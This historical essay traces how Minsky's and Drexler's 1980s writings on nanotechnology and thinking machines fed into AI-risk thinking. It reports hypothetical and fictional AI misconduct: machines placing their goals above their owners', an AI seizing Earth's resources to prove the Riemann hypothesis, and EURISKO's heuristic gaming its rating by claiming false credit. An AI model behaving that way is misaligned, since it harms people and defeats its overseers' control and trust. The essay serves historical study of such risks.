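# Marvin Minsky, Eric Drexler and the nanotechnology route into AI risk thinking

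## Minsky, Drexler and molecular nanotechnology before 1986

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician and computer scientist who helped found the field of artificial intelligence (AI). K. Eric Drexler (born 1955) is an American engineer who proposed molecular nanotechnology, which means building things by placing atoms and molecules precisely. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), for which Minsky wrote the foreword, Drexler warned that self-replicating machines and thinking machines could each end human life. Minsky later supervised Drexler's doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

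Starting in the late 1990s, a few people, including the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, began to work on the danger that a machine far more capable than people might destroy humanity or take control from it. Their work grew into the field now called AI safety. Some of the earliest people in the field had read Drexler or knew people around the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology.

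### Minsky and the society of mind

By the mid-1980s, few people had more authority than Minsky on what machines might one day do. He took a mathematics degree at Harvard in 1950 and a doctorate at Princeton in 1954. As a graduate student he built SNARC, which his obituary in Communications of the ACM described as the first randomly wired neural network learning machine. In 1956 he took part in the Dartmouth workshop, the summer meeting that historians usually treat as the start of AI research. He joined MIT in 1958, and a year later he and John McCarthy began the project that became MIT's AI laboratory. In 1969 he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and published *Perceptrons* with his colleague Seymour Papert. Some researchers blame the book, a mathematical study of what simple neural networks cannot do, for the neglect of such networks in the 1970s.

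Minsky published his own theory of the mind in book form in 1986, as *The Society of Mind*, after more than a decade of work, much of it with Papert. He argued that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents. Each agent does something so simple that it needs no thought, and intelligence comes from how the agents connect. His best-known example is a child stacking blocks. An agent named Builder only switches on other agents: one picks a spot for the tower, one adds a block, and one checks whether the tower is high enough. The agent that adds a block relies in turn on agents that find a block, grasp it and move it. None of these agents understands what a tower is. If Minsky was right, a human mind is one of many possible arrangements of simple machinery, and engineers could build others. He expected some computers to eventually become more intelligent than most people,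 though he thought the pace very hard to predict.

### AI in the mid-1980s, and the idea of an intelligence explosion

The machines of the time were far from that. The main commercial success was the expert system, a program that applies hundreds or thousands of if-then rules that its builders have drawn from human specialists. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford wrote in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to identify blood infections and suggest antibiotics. XCON, at the Digital Equipment Corporation, worked out which parts a customer's computer order required. Such programs could do well within their narrow subjects but couldn't handle questions slightly outside them, because they had none of the ordinary knowledge that a child has about objects and people.

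Governments were spending heavily all the same. Japan began its Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year programme to build parallel computers for logical reasoning. The United States followed in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a military programme whose goals included a self-driving vehicle and an automated assistant for fighter pilots. Drexler (1985) mentioned both programmes in *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, a talk he gave that May, when describing where technology was heading. He put the cost of the American one at almost a billion dollars.

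The idea that machines might far surpass human ability was older than any of this. Superintelligence now means a machine intelligence far beyond human ability in nearly all fields. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that would surpass people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

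Good's argument also needs a premise he did not spell out, that each round of improvement does not become so much harder than the last that the process stalls. He treated the explosion as beyond question. The idea was in print two decades before *Engines of Creation* and had reached popular fiction by 1968, when Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* described "Minsky and Good" discovering in the 1980s how to make artificial neural networks generate themselves. Minsky advised on the film version.

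### Drexler and the 1981 paper

Drexler worked on space settlement before he turned to molecular machines. In the early 1970s he read *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report that used computer models to argue that population and industry would outrun the Earth's resources within about a century. One answer was to look for resources beyond Earth. In his first year at MIT, Drexler looked for someone working on this and found Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who was designing large settlements in orbit. Drexler took part in NASA's summer studies on space colonies in 1975 and 1976, helped O'Neill build a prototype of a mass driver (an electromagnetic launcher for moving material off the Moon), and wrote a master's thesis on solar sails. He was also active in the L5 Society, which campaigned for space settlement.

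That mixture of interests was less odd at the time than it looks now. In *California's Visioneers*, the historian W. Patrick McCray (2012) describes space colonisation, nanotechnology and life extension as products of one Californian scene that took shape from the 1970s, backed by private institutes and technology investors. Drexler spent most of those years in Massachusetts, but the ideas and many of the people were the same.

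While working on space industry, Drexler kept up with molecular biology. He later recalled noticing that biologists were describing machines, and asking as an engineer what else one could build with them. He gave his answer in *Molecular engineering* (1981), a four-page article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It opens with the physicist Richard Feynman's suggestion, in a 1959 lecture, that machines could build smaller machines, and those still smaller ones, down towards the scale of molecules. Drexler proposed starting with molecules instead. Cells already contain molecular machines, including motors, pumps and the ribosome, which assembles proteins according to genetic instructions. Genetic engineers could already make bacteria produce any protein they specified, but they could not predict what shape a new protein would fold into.

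Most chemists took this for a fatal gap, since nobody could predict how natural proteins fold. Drexler replied that designing a protein to fold predictably is easier than predicting how a natural one folds. Natural selection favours proteins that fold correctly, whether or not a chemist could predict the fold, so random mutations accumulate until a natural protein is only just stable. An engineer can choose proteins whose folds are easy to predict. There are about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences for a protein of 1,000 amino acids. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, 10⁶⁰⁰ usable sequences would remain. The argument held up reasonably well in its first test. In a 1988 note, Drexler could point to a small protein that chemists had designed from scratch and that was considerably more stable than natural proteins of its size, although the general problem of predicting natural folds was still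 unsolved.

In the next stage of the plan, protein machines would hold reacting molecules in exact positions, so that chemical bonds formed where the designer wanted them instead of wherever molecules happened to collide in a solution. In the final stage, those machines would use tougher materials to build a second generation that could work without water and at extreme temperatures. Drexler rejected the objection that evolution would have produced such devices if they were possible, because the same reasoning would rule out the wheel. He supported each step by analogy with something that nature or industry had already done, but he offered no detailed design. Even if every analogy held, the steps might not work together, and chemists raised this objection for decades.

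Drexler did not use the words "assembler", "replicator" or "nanotechnology" in the article. He mentioned self-copying in a parenthesis about cost, remarking that automated molecular factories could make more production equipment with almost no labour. On risk, he wrote only that people concerned with humanity's long-range future would have to consider the "opportunities and dangers" of the technology.

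### Assemblers and replicators

By 1985 Drexler had developed both his terms and his concerns about molecular nanotechnology. He was lecturing widely on "replicating assemblers", according to Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. An assembler is a hypothetical molecular machine that follows a program to build almost any stable structure by moving reactive molecules into place. It would be something like an industrial robot arm shrunk to the size of a few proteins. Drexler included the "almost" because he accepted that no assembler could make some arrangements of atoms, though he thought these would not matter much to engineers.

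A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, such as a bacterium. In Drexler's scheme, an assembler can also be a replicator, but only with other equipment and supplies. A passage of *Engines of Creation*, reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, lists what it needs: raw materials and energy, machinery to process them, a molecular tape that holds the instructions, and a reader that turns the tape into movements of the assembler's arm. The tape has to include instructions for copying each of these parts and the tape itself.

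In his May 1985 talk, Drexler said that one such device could turn into a ton of them in a day or so. If the first device weighs about as much as a bacterium, a trillionth of a gram, sixty doublings give roughly a ton. Some bacteria double every twenty minutes under good conditions, and at that pace sixty doublings take twenty hours. Bacteria never get that far, because they run out of food or something eats them. Drexler pointed out that artificial replicators might escape such ecological limits, unless their designers built in other limits.

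By then Drexler thought that replicators could serve as programmable germs for warfare and that molecular devices could control minds. He also thought that whoever made the decisive breakthroughs would hold more power than any group had held before, and he expected a race as urgent as the Manhattan Project. He wanted time to prepare, but he did not want to halt the research, partly because he thought hostile governments would continue it. In 1982, IBM researchers announced the scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a needle with a precision finer than an atom's width. Drexler saw a possible shortcut to assemblers and, as he put it, "I said nothing about it." This is his own account from three years later, and the microscope was already public. Still, it shows that he was already weighing whether to talk about a technology because of what others might do with it.

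Drexler was speaking at a life extension festival, to people interested in cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He recommended nanotechnology to them as an indirect way of winning converts to life extension. He thought people who resisted talk of immortality would take an interest in the economic and strategic questions, including the dangers, and then accept life extension as a consequence. A sceptic could read his warnings as recruitment. But the warnings also made his message less appealing to this audience, who had good reason to want the technology soon, because he said it would be safer to have it later.

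In the talk, Drexler expected AI to speed up engineering. He thought computer-aided design and robotics would begin compressing decades of engineering into far less time in "around 20 years, plus or minus 10". Automated engineering systems would eventually work about a million times faster than human engineers, a figure he took from the relative speeds of nerves and electronics. This resembles Good's intelligence explosion in that machines speed up the design of machines. But Drexler's systems here do what people ask of them, and this part of his forecast includes nothing like Good's condition about keeping the machine docile.

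### How the two men met

It is unclear when or how Minsky and Drexler met. They overlapped at MIT from the 1970s, when Minsky was a famous professor and Drexler was a student in a different department. In the 1981 article Drexler thanked five people for comments and criticism, but not Minsky, which is weak evidence that the two were not yet working closely.

They also had the space movement in common. The National Space Society's *NSS Pays Tribute to Late NSS Governor Dr. Marvin Minsky* places Minsky on the Citizens Advisory Council on National Space Policy in 1981, and describes Drexler as an early activist who helped to start the society. Gluckman (1981), in *Space, The Crucial Frontier*, covered the council's founding meeting of 30 January to 1 February for the L5 Society's newsletter. He named John McCarthy among those present, but neither Minsky nor Drexler. However, he named only some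 of the thirty or so participants, and the council planned to keep meeting, so Minsky may well have come later. The tribute dates from 2016 and gets the date of Minsky's death wrong by ten days.

The firmest link between Minsky and Drexler is the MIT Nanotechnology Study Group. Drexler had gathered this group of students and others by early 1985, and some of them read drafts of his book, *Engines of Creation*. Christine Peterson, who co-founded the Foresight Institute and was in a position to know, having married Drexler in 1981, wrote in the institute's notice of Minsky's death that his role as an adviser went back to that group. In his foreword to the book, Minsky wrote that Drexler had been airing his ideas "for many years" among scientists around MIT. So the two were in contact by about the mid-1980s, most likely through the study group, and may have known each other for some years before.

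### Influence and resemblance

Minsky's support and Drexler's book may have carried ideas about dangerous machines to the people who founded AI safety work, but friendships and shared institutions alone do not establish that they did. Judging this requires distinguishing three grades of evidence, and the period before 1986 contains an example of each.

The strongest evidence of influence is citation. Drexler cited Feynman's lecture in the opening sentence of his 1981 article, so he certainly knew it. But authors can cite predecessors they found late, and Drexler came across the lecture around 1979 or 1980, when he was already developing his own ideas.

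Access is weaker evidence. It means that an author had the chance to take up an idea, through a teacher, a mailing list or a book, but doesn't say that he did. Drexler began a 2018 talk on superintelligent AI by naming Minsky as the chairman of his doctoral committee. That establishes years of access, but not which of Drexler's thoughts about AI, if any, came from Minsky, or which Minsky got from him. In *Virtual Molecular Reality*, a talk on computing and molecular manufacturing, Minsky joked that an MIT professor gets the best teachers, "like Eric Drexler", and that they are called students.

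Similarity between two texts is the weakest evidence that one influenced the other. Drexler says he worked out that molecular machines could repair frozen tissue before he checked out Robert Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality*, the founding book of cryonics, from the MIT library. Ettinger had already written there about repairing cells molecule by molecule, so anyone comparing the two texts would have guessed that Drexler got the idea from him. Similarly, a later writer on AI who describes a machine that improves itself until nobody can stop it may have taken the idea from Drexler or Good, or may have arrived at it independently.

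## What Minsky published: the warning of 1984 and the foreword of 1986

In 1984, Minsky warned in the afterword to a science fiction novel that programs able to improve themselves might put their own goals ahead of people's. Two years later he wrote the foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, the first thing its readers would come to, and did not mention this danger.

### The afterword to *True Names*

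The novel was *True Names* by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist in San Diego. He finished it in 1980, and Bluejay Books published an edition in November 1984 with an afterword by Minsky. The main characters are hackers who meet in a simulated world, where programs take the form of castles, frogs and spells. One figure there, the Mailman, communicates only by teleprinter and after long delays, so the others assume he is far away. He turns out to be a program. A National Security Agency team had written a small piece of software to protect large computer systems, and designed it to live inside them and slowly gain power and awareness, whatever mistakes the operators made. The managers cancelled the project, partly because they saw the parallel with Frankenstein, but somebody left a copy running. The Mailman answers slowly because he needs hours of processing for a few seconds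 of self-awareness.

Most of Minsky's afterword is about how people use things they do not understand, and the warning takes up only a few paragraphs in the middle. A driver can steer a car without knowing how the engine works. Minsky argued that the conscious part of the mind likewise uses simple symbols to steer the rest of the brain, as Vinge's hackers do with their computers. *A Minsky Bibliography*, an annotated list of his work on MIT's website, describes the afterword's remarks on symbols but mentions no risks.

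Minsky came to his warning through a prediction about programming. He expected programmers to stop writing out detailed procedures and instead express what they wanted in words, gestures or examples, from which "immense, intelligent, intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He looked forward to this, because users care about what a program does, not how it works. But he saw three risks in it. The printed afterword begins with self-deception. Another version, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984), dated 1 October, begins with delegation, which makes the argument easier to follow.

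Minsky wrote that delegation is dangerous because a master who lets a servant choose the means no longer understands how the wish will come true. The more methods the servant can choose from, the more accidents can happen, and the master may not discover that the servant has misread the goal until it is "too late to turn back". He thought this applied to any servant, human or programmed. He pointed to Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive it as compensation when a machine kills their son. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, had already applied Jacobs's story to machines in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964).

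People entrust goals to builders and lawyers every day, usually without disaster. Later in the essay, Minsky makes a point that helps explain this, though he does not connect it to the risks. He says people overestimate how well they explain things to each other, because they share so much common sense that they rarely need to explain much. A human servant knows without being told that two hundred pounds is not worth a son. A machine would have to learn this or get it from its programmers, and in 1984 nobody knew how to give a machine common sense.

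The risk of self-deception comes from believing that we know what we want and merely can't express it clearly. Minsky thought this belief rested on a false picture of the self as a single entity with "pure and unmixed wishes, intentions, and goals". In his society of mind theory, a mind is made up of many agents that often conflict, so it has no single set of wishes for a better programming language to express. If he is right, a machine that understood every word perfectly could still go wrong, because it would have to choose between its owner's conflicting wishes, and the owner might not recognise the result as what he wanted. This is the most original part of the warning, and it doesn't depend on the whole theory, since ordinary ambivalence is enough to cause the problem.

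The last risk, which Minsky called the ultimate one, arises when people build goal-seeking programs that make themselves more and more powerful through learning and "self-evolution". He thought people would be tempted to do this both for the power and to avoid the work of deciding what they want. He compared them to someone who is offered three wishes by a genie and uses the first to ask what he wants most. With machines that powerful, Minsky warned, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for them to place their goals ahead of ours.

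All his examples of this come from fiction. The first is Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), about robots directed to serve people and guard them from harm. In Muehlhauser's (2012) summary, the robots interfere with every aspect of human life and lobotomise those who resist. Minsky also mentions the computer in the novel *Colossus*, which takes charge to protect people from an unsuspected enemy, and HAL in *2001*, which judges its human crew inadequate to their mission. He says the Mailman simply has motives of its own.

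Vinge explains the Mailman slightly differently in the novel. The character who works out where the Mailman came from says that he was only doing what his designers had built him to do. He was protecting the computer system from everyone, including its owners. This makes him more like Williamson's robots than a machine with new ambitions. The difference matters for preventing such failures, because a designer can try to correct a badly chosen goal before switching the machine on, but that does not help if the machine later acquires a goal nobody gave it. Minsky's phrase about machines placing their goals ahead of ours covers both cases, and he did not separate them.

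Good's hopes for an ultraintelligent machine had depended on its being docile. Minsky, who does not mention Good in the afterword, thought very little would have to go wrong for a self-improving machine to stop being docile. But he did not estimate how likely this was or explain how it would happen inside a program. Stories show what he was afraid of, but they are not evidence that real machines would behave that way. He did not explain why people could not switch the machine off early, apart from remarking that they might notice the problem too late. He proposed no safeguard, and in the next paragraph he turned to whether a person could build a second self inside a computer.

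### The foreword to *Engines of Creation*

Minsky opened the foreword to Drexler's book by calling it "enormously original" and its thinking "technically sound". He then gave reasons to distrust such forecasts. He thought science fiction writers such as Jules Verne, H. G. Wells and Arthur C. Clarke had predicted the future better than most scientists, perhaps because they paid as much attention to a society's pressures and choices as to its machines. Clarke had said that nobody could predict the details of technology more than about fifty years ahead. Minsky attributed this limit to two things: anyone who could see clearly which inventions would work could probably build them sooner than that, and the social changes along the way are just as hard to guess. He therefore compared looking far ahead to building "a very tall and slender tower of reasoning", which tends to fall.

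Minsky gave no numbers, but simple arithmetic shows why. If a forecast needs ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Minsky's remedy was to support each important step in several different ways before starting on the next. If each step has two independent arguments behind it, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing, both fail only 1 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten steps hold then rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. This improvement depends on the arguments being independent. Two analogies with living cells give less protection, because both may fail if artificial molecular machines differ from cells in some important way.

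Minsky said that Drexler met this standard because he started from the soundest technical knowledge of the day and supported each important argument in several ways. For example, Drexler argued that engineers could build thinking machines by copying the structure of the brain, even if programmers never worked out how thought works. Minsky also worried that hopes and fears unconsciously bias everyone's judgment, so he credited Drexler with exposing his ideas to both sceptics and enthusiasts around MIT and sometimes changing his views after listening to them.

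These are good reasons to take Drexler seriously, but they are about how he worked. Minsky did not work through any chemical reaction or calculation in the foreword. He was as well placed as anyone to judge what Drexler wrote about computers, but the main dispute over molecular nanotechnology was about chemistry, where Minsky's opinion counted for less than his reputation might suggest.

In his summary of the book, Minsky moved from machines that stack atoms to stronger materials and better spacecraft, and then to tiny devices that could travel through capillaries and repair cells. He ended with intelligent machines, writing that engineers might assemble them from "trillions of nanoscopic parallel-processing devices" that would make descriptions, compare them with recorded patterns and use memories of their earlier experiments. This sounds more like Minsky's own theory than Drexler's book,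 whose most detailed design imitates the brain, with a tiny computer for each synapse. Minsky seems to have seen nanotechnology as a way to build the society of mind out of physical parts.

This does not quite fit with what Minsky had written two years earlier. In the *True Names* afterword, he noted that a million bits of computer memory had cost a million dollars in 1960 and now cost a hundred. He concluded that size was no longer the obstacle to thinking machines, and that the only thing missing was "most of the knowledge" needed to make them intelligent. Trillions of processors would not provide that knowledge by themselves. Minsky probably expected the machines to learn it, since he imagined them with memories of their own experiments. But in 1984 he had feared that programs would make themselves too powerful by methods that included learning.

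Minsky wrote that once people began stacking atoms, fifty years could bring more change than everything since near-medieval times. He thought recent inventions had done little by comparison, since television had changed life less than radio, and radio less than the telephone. He expected nanotechnology to affect material life more than electricity had, or than the change from sticks and stones to metals and cement. He compared AI's effect on how people think with only two earlier inventions, language and writing.

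But the foreword contains almost nothing about danger. Minsky wrote that people could direct the new technologies toward "wealth or poverty, health or sickness, peace or war", and he praised Drexler for offering ways to evaluate the possibilities. He did not mention machines that might put their own goals first, or gray goo, Drexler's name for runaway replicators that consume the living world, although Drexler spent much of the second half of the book on how to survive such things. Minsky must have known about the problem with AI, since he had published his own account of it. He may have left the warnings to Drexler, as foreword writers often do. A reader who knew Minsky only from these pages would conclude that he trusted the engineering and expected enormous changes, but would not learn that he worried about where thinking machines might lead.

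### Where Drexler's quotation from Minsky came from

Drexler also quotes Minsky in the book's fifth chapter, on thinking machines. Minsky had said that the modestly intelligent machines of the near future promise only the wealth and comfort of "tireless, obedient, and inexpensive servants". The quotation may come from the *True Names* afterword, because the 1984 warning there is about the danger of leaving too much to servants. If it does, that would prove Drexler had read the warning before he finished his book.

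In his notes, Drexler gives the source of the Minsky quotation as page 65 of *U.S. News & World Report* for 2 November 1981, published three years before the afterword. The quotation also makes a different point from the warning. Minsky was describing how useful obedient machines would soon be, and Drexler quotes him to make clear that the dramatic breakthroughs are still years away. In the notes to chapters 2 to 15, which include all his chapters on AI and its dangers, Drexler cites neither Vinge nor the afterword.

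Drexler may also have come across the warning in a draft of *The Society of Mind*. In the notes to the same chapter, he says he had reviewed much of the book in manuscript. According to its *Glossary and Bibliography*, Minsky adapted the description of consciousness in section 6.1 from his afterword to *True Names*. He had also given the name "Society of Mind" to the October 1984 version of the afterword, which contains all three risks, so a draft Drexler read may have included the warning. But the glossary credits the afterword only for the account of consciousness, and even if Drexler did read the warning in manuscript, that wouldn't show that it influenced him.

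Both men used the image of a genie. Minsky's granted three wishes, and Drexler's was a "genie machine", an AI that produces whatever people ask for. Drexler cites "Arabian legend and universal common sense", not Minsky, as reasons to take the dangers seriously, and anyone who knew the *Arabian Nights* could have thought of the comparison. Drexler's talk of May 1985, six months after the afterword came out, contained no such caution about automated engineering, though the omission does not prove much. His book does not show that he had read Minsky's warning, although the two men knew each other and he could easily have asked about it.

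### How reviewers used Minsky's name

The foreword had a clearer effect. Kirkus Reviews (1986), which reviews books for librarians and booksellers before publication, began its notice of 15 April with Minsky. The reviewer said that readers might presume the book was about ever smaller computers, because an "artificial-intelligence authority" had written the foreword, and that they would be right. The reviewer called Minsky's view "bullish" and said that Drexler more than matched it, but also criticised the book for a good deal of "cockeyed optimism", blurry thinking and misquotations, and said that some critics would call the whole business preposterous. The review mentioned the evils of nanotechnology and Drexler's call for safeguards, but attributed these concerns to Drexler alone and presented Minsky only as an optimist. That was a fair reading of the foreword, but it did not reflect what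 Minsky had written in 1984.

COMPUTE!'s *Editor's Notes* (1987) relied more heavily on Minsky. In this editorial in the home computer magazine's October issue, Richard Mansfield assured readers that Drexler was not "a mystic on the fringes of modern science", despite the astonishing claims in his book. Mansfield wrote that noted scientists backed Drexler's ideas, but named only Minsky. He also wrote that replicators could get out of hand, that machines might think far more deeply and quickly than people, and that the first replicators could make human muscle and mind irrelevant.

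In the foreword, Minsky said that Drexler's thinking was technically sound, but he did not endorse any of those warnings. Mansfield treated his technical judgment as support for Drexler's ideas in general. That step is understandable, since the danger from replicators deserves attention if assemblers are possible. But the danger also depends on whether replicators could survive outside a laboratory and whether defences against them would work, and Minsky discussed neither question. His name made it easier for people to take Drexler's warnings seriously, whether or not he agreed with them.

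The book also reached AI researchers who could judge it for themselves. One was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, whose two-page *Book Review* (Moravec, 1986) appeared in the October issue of *Technology Review*, a magazine published at MIT. Two years later, he wrote in *Mind Children* that intelligent machines threatened human existence.

### The Riemann hypothesis thought experiment

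The example of AI risk for which later writers give Minsky the most credit concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It appears in neither the afterword nor the foreword. In the example, someone asks an AI to prove the hypothesis. The AI works out that more computing power would improve its chances, so it takes over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. People die because they and everything they need to live are made of material the AI can use, not because it wants to hurt them.

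The request has a definite end, since a proof would satisfy it, but it sets no limit on what the machine may use or destroy to find one. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. This does not test the argument, which is about a machine that pursues its goal without such a limit.

The idea fits Minsky's warning that delegation grows more dangerous as the servant has more choice of methods, and it is sharper than anything in the afterword. In *The Monkey's Paw* and *With Folded Hands*, the harm comes from a badly worded wish or a duty defined too broadly. Here the request is harmless and the machine understands it, and the harm comes entirely from the means the machine uses.

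It is much less clear when or where Minsky suggested this. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They write that Minsky "once suggested" the scenario, and they conclude that even a program meant only for chess or theorems needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself. They give no date or publication for his suggestion. The passage cites a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, an American AI researcher, so they wrote it in 2008 or later.

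An older written version of the scenario appears in section 5.2.6 of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length study of how to design an AI that stays benevolent. *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, an entry in the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, cites that section for a fuller discussion. The entry describes a more extreme form of the scenario, in which the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computing material, and says that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, in slightly different words. Yudkowsky's study is the earliest record that either trail of references leads to, and it appeared seventeen years after the *True Names* afterword.

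Minsky may well have described the scenario in a lecture or a conversation long before anyone wrote it down. If so, it could have reached Yudkowsky, who came to the subject through Vinge's fiction, without passing through Drexler. But we can't tell from a scenario first recorded in 2001 what Minsky was telling Drexler in the 1980s.

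## What Engines of Creation said about thinking machines

Drexler set out most of his argument about AI in two chapters of *Engines of Creation*. In chapter 5, he argued that machines would come to think and then do engineering far faster than people can. In chapter 11, he asked how such machines might harm people and how engineers could build trustworthy ones. In his May 1985 talk, he had treated automated engineers as tools that do what people ask. But he dated the book's first afterword June 1985, so he had probably drafted the book's warnings about AI before the talk.

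### Why Drexler thought machines could think

Drexler started from evolution. Some bacteria swim straight while conditions improve and tumble off in a new direction when conditions get worse. A flatworm can learn by trial and error which way to turn in a simple maze. Animals with some internal model of the world can imagine an action and drop it if it seems dangerous, a point Drexler took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People also copy ideas from one another and revise the standards by which they judge them. Drexler saw variation and selection at every one of these levels, and no need for a special mental substance. If evolution had made minds out of ordinary matter without understanding anything, he thought engineers could make them too.

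Some critics said that people could never build machines smarter than themselves. Drexler answered that our speechless ancestors had produced more intelligent descendants without even thinking about it. This is a good reply to the claim that such machines are impossible in principle, but it is little help in estimating how long engineers would need, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years. Drexler thought that programming a genuine AI would take new science, which put it "beyond firm projection", and he was more confident about assemblers.

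He also thought that goals evolve, because something that regularly brings good results comes to seem good in itself. This was how he explained people's attachment to honesty and to knowledge for its own sake. A machine that learned this way might come to value power or deception in themselves if it found them useful often enough. Drexler did not draw that conclusion in the chapter, although it would have given him a reason why a machine's goals might drift from its makers'.

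### Technical AI and social AI

Drexler divided AI into technical AI, which deals with the physical world, and social AI, which deals with human minds. Research on technical AI leads towards automated engineering and science, while research on social AI leads towards machines that pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by keyboard with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected technical AI to matter sooner, because an engineering system only has to produce good designs, while a machine that passes for human has to be intelligent and also imitate human knowledge and ways of thinking. He also thought technical AI would do more to speed up the race for new technology, including the race to build assemblers.

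The division let Drexler set aside the long argument about whether machines can really think, which nobody needs to settle before worrying about a machine that designs weapons. He also used the division to answer Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued that nobody could ever program a digital computer to do everything the human intellect does. Drexler replied that even if Dreyfus was right, designing an engine or a circuit did not require what Dreyfus counted as genuine intelligence.

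AI developed in a different order from the one Drexler expected. In the early 2020s, language models trained on huge amounts of human writing could hold a convincing conversation, but no AI could do an engineer's whole job unaided. Drexler had assumed that imitating people was an extra burden, but human writing turned out to be the most plentiful material for a machine to learn from. He was more accurate in a note at the back of the book, which said the boundary between technical systems and those that imitate people could easily blur, because people who wanted useful technical systems would try to make them understand human speech and desires.

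### EURISKO

Drexler's main evidence that machines could design things was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford. Most design software of the time could adjust a design but couldn't learn from it for the next one. EURISKO used heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some were for choosing topics to explore, some for exploring them or judging the results, and some for producing new heuristics and rating old ones, so the program could change its own methods. Lenat applied it to mathematics, three-dimensional circuits, oil spills and plumbing, among other things, and Drexler wrote that it had come up with electronic devices that surprised its designers.

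EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller TCS, a futuristic naval war game in which each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, following two hundred pages of rules. Lenat gave EURISKO the rules, some starting heuristics and a program that simulated battles. EURISKO ran all night, testing fleets against each other and learning from the results, and in the morning Lenat threw out poor designs and guided it. In 1981 he entered the national tournament with a fleet so odd that the other players laughed at it, and he won every round. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again with a very different fleet. In 1983 they told him they would cancel the competition if he entered and won, so he stayed away.

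Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and EURISKO about 40 per cent, which is a good reason not to call the program an automated designer. The game also suited the method unusually well, because its rules were complete and a computer could work out who would win a battle. Engineers rarely have a simulator that good. Still, no one connected with the program, including Lenat, had played the game before, so EURISKO was not just repeating an expert's advice.

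EURISKO also failed in a way that now looks more important than its victories. One heuristic it generated earned the highest possible rating by listing itself as a co-discoverer of every valuable new conjecture, though it had discovered nothing. Researchers now call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Drexler called such rules parasites, and wrote that Lenat had improved the program's "mental immune system" by adding heuristics to get rid of them. Drexler treated the problem as a nuisance that a good programmer could deal with. He did not ask what would happen if a much more capable system found flaws in its instructions faster than its programmer could repair them.

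Drexler expected engineers to hand over their work to machines gradually. At first an engineer would sketch a design and the machine would refine and test it. Later the engineer would type in broader goals and choose among the results, and eventually software would produce bold new designs without human help. At each stage people would have good reason to delegate a bit more, a habit that had worried Minsky in 1984.

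### Copying the brain

Nobody knew how to program general intelligence, but Drexler argued that engineers could build it by copying the brain, without understanding how the mind works. Molecular machines the size of viruses would study the brain cell by cell, or molecule by molecule where necessary. Once biologists knew how neurons behave, engineers would build artificial ones that behave the same way but faster, and connect them in the pattern of a real brain. He wrote that this approach "seems guaranteed to work".

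Drexler's claim that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks was too strong. A photocopier works because only the pattern of ink matters, and its makers know that. Somebody copying a brain must capture everything that affects thought, including chemical signals and the changes in synapses that store what a person learns. Drexler tried to allow for this by giving each of the roughly quadrillion synapses its own tiny computer, with about 3.7 kilobytes of fast memory and 275 kilobytes of slower memory. He estimated that the computers and their memory would fit into 0.6 cubic centimetres and that the wiring would add very little. But if the builders missed some mechanism and the copy failed, they would have trouble finding the fault, because they would not know how the copy was supposed to think.

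The same ignorance makes a working copy hard to trust, because its builders could not read its intentions from its circuits any better than a neurologist can read a patient's from a scan. Drexler used the brain-copying route to argue that AI was coming and did not discuss what it would mean for controlling AI.

### An engineer's year in ten seconds

Drexler then estimated how fast an artificial brain might run. Synapses respond in thousandths of a second, and the fastest experimental switches of the mid-1980s responded about a hundred million times faster. Signals travel along nerves at less than 100 metres a second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. He used the lower ratio, a million, as a cautious estimate.

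Drexler's example of a thinking machine is a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of circuits and cooling channels. It draws 15 megawatts, and three tons of boiling-hot water flow out of it every minute. Every ten seconds, it uses about a dollar's worth of electricity and does as much design work as an engineer does in a year of eight-hour days.

The arithmetic is sound. Ten seconds at a million times human speed gives ten million seconds of thinking, or about 2,800 hours, close to the 2,920 hours in a year of eight-hour days. In an hour the machine would complete about 360 of these working years. Fifteen megawatts is a million times 15 watts, and a human brain uses close to 15 watts. That much power would heat three tons of water a minute by about 72 °C, enough to bring room-temperature water nearly to boiling.

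The estimate depends on thinking speed rising in proportion to switching speed. This is reasonable for a faithful copy of a brain, which would go through the same steps in the same order, only faster. It does not hold for computers in general, because faster switching does not correct a bad program. The computers of 1986 already switched far faster than neurons but could do hardly any of what a brain does, and Drexler himself called direct physical comparison "almost useless".

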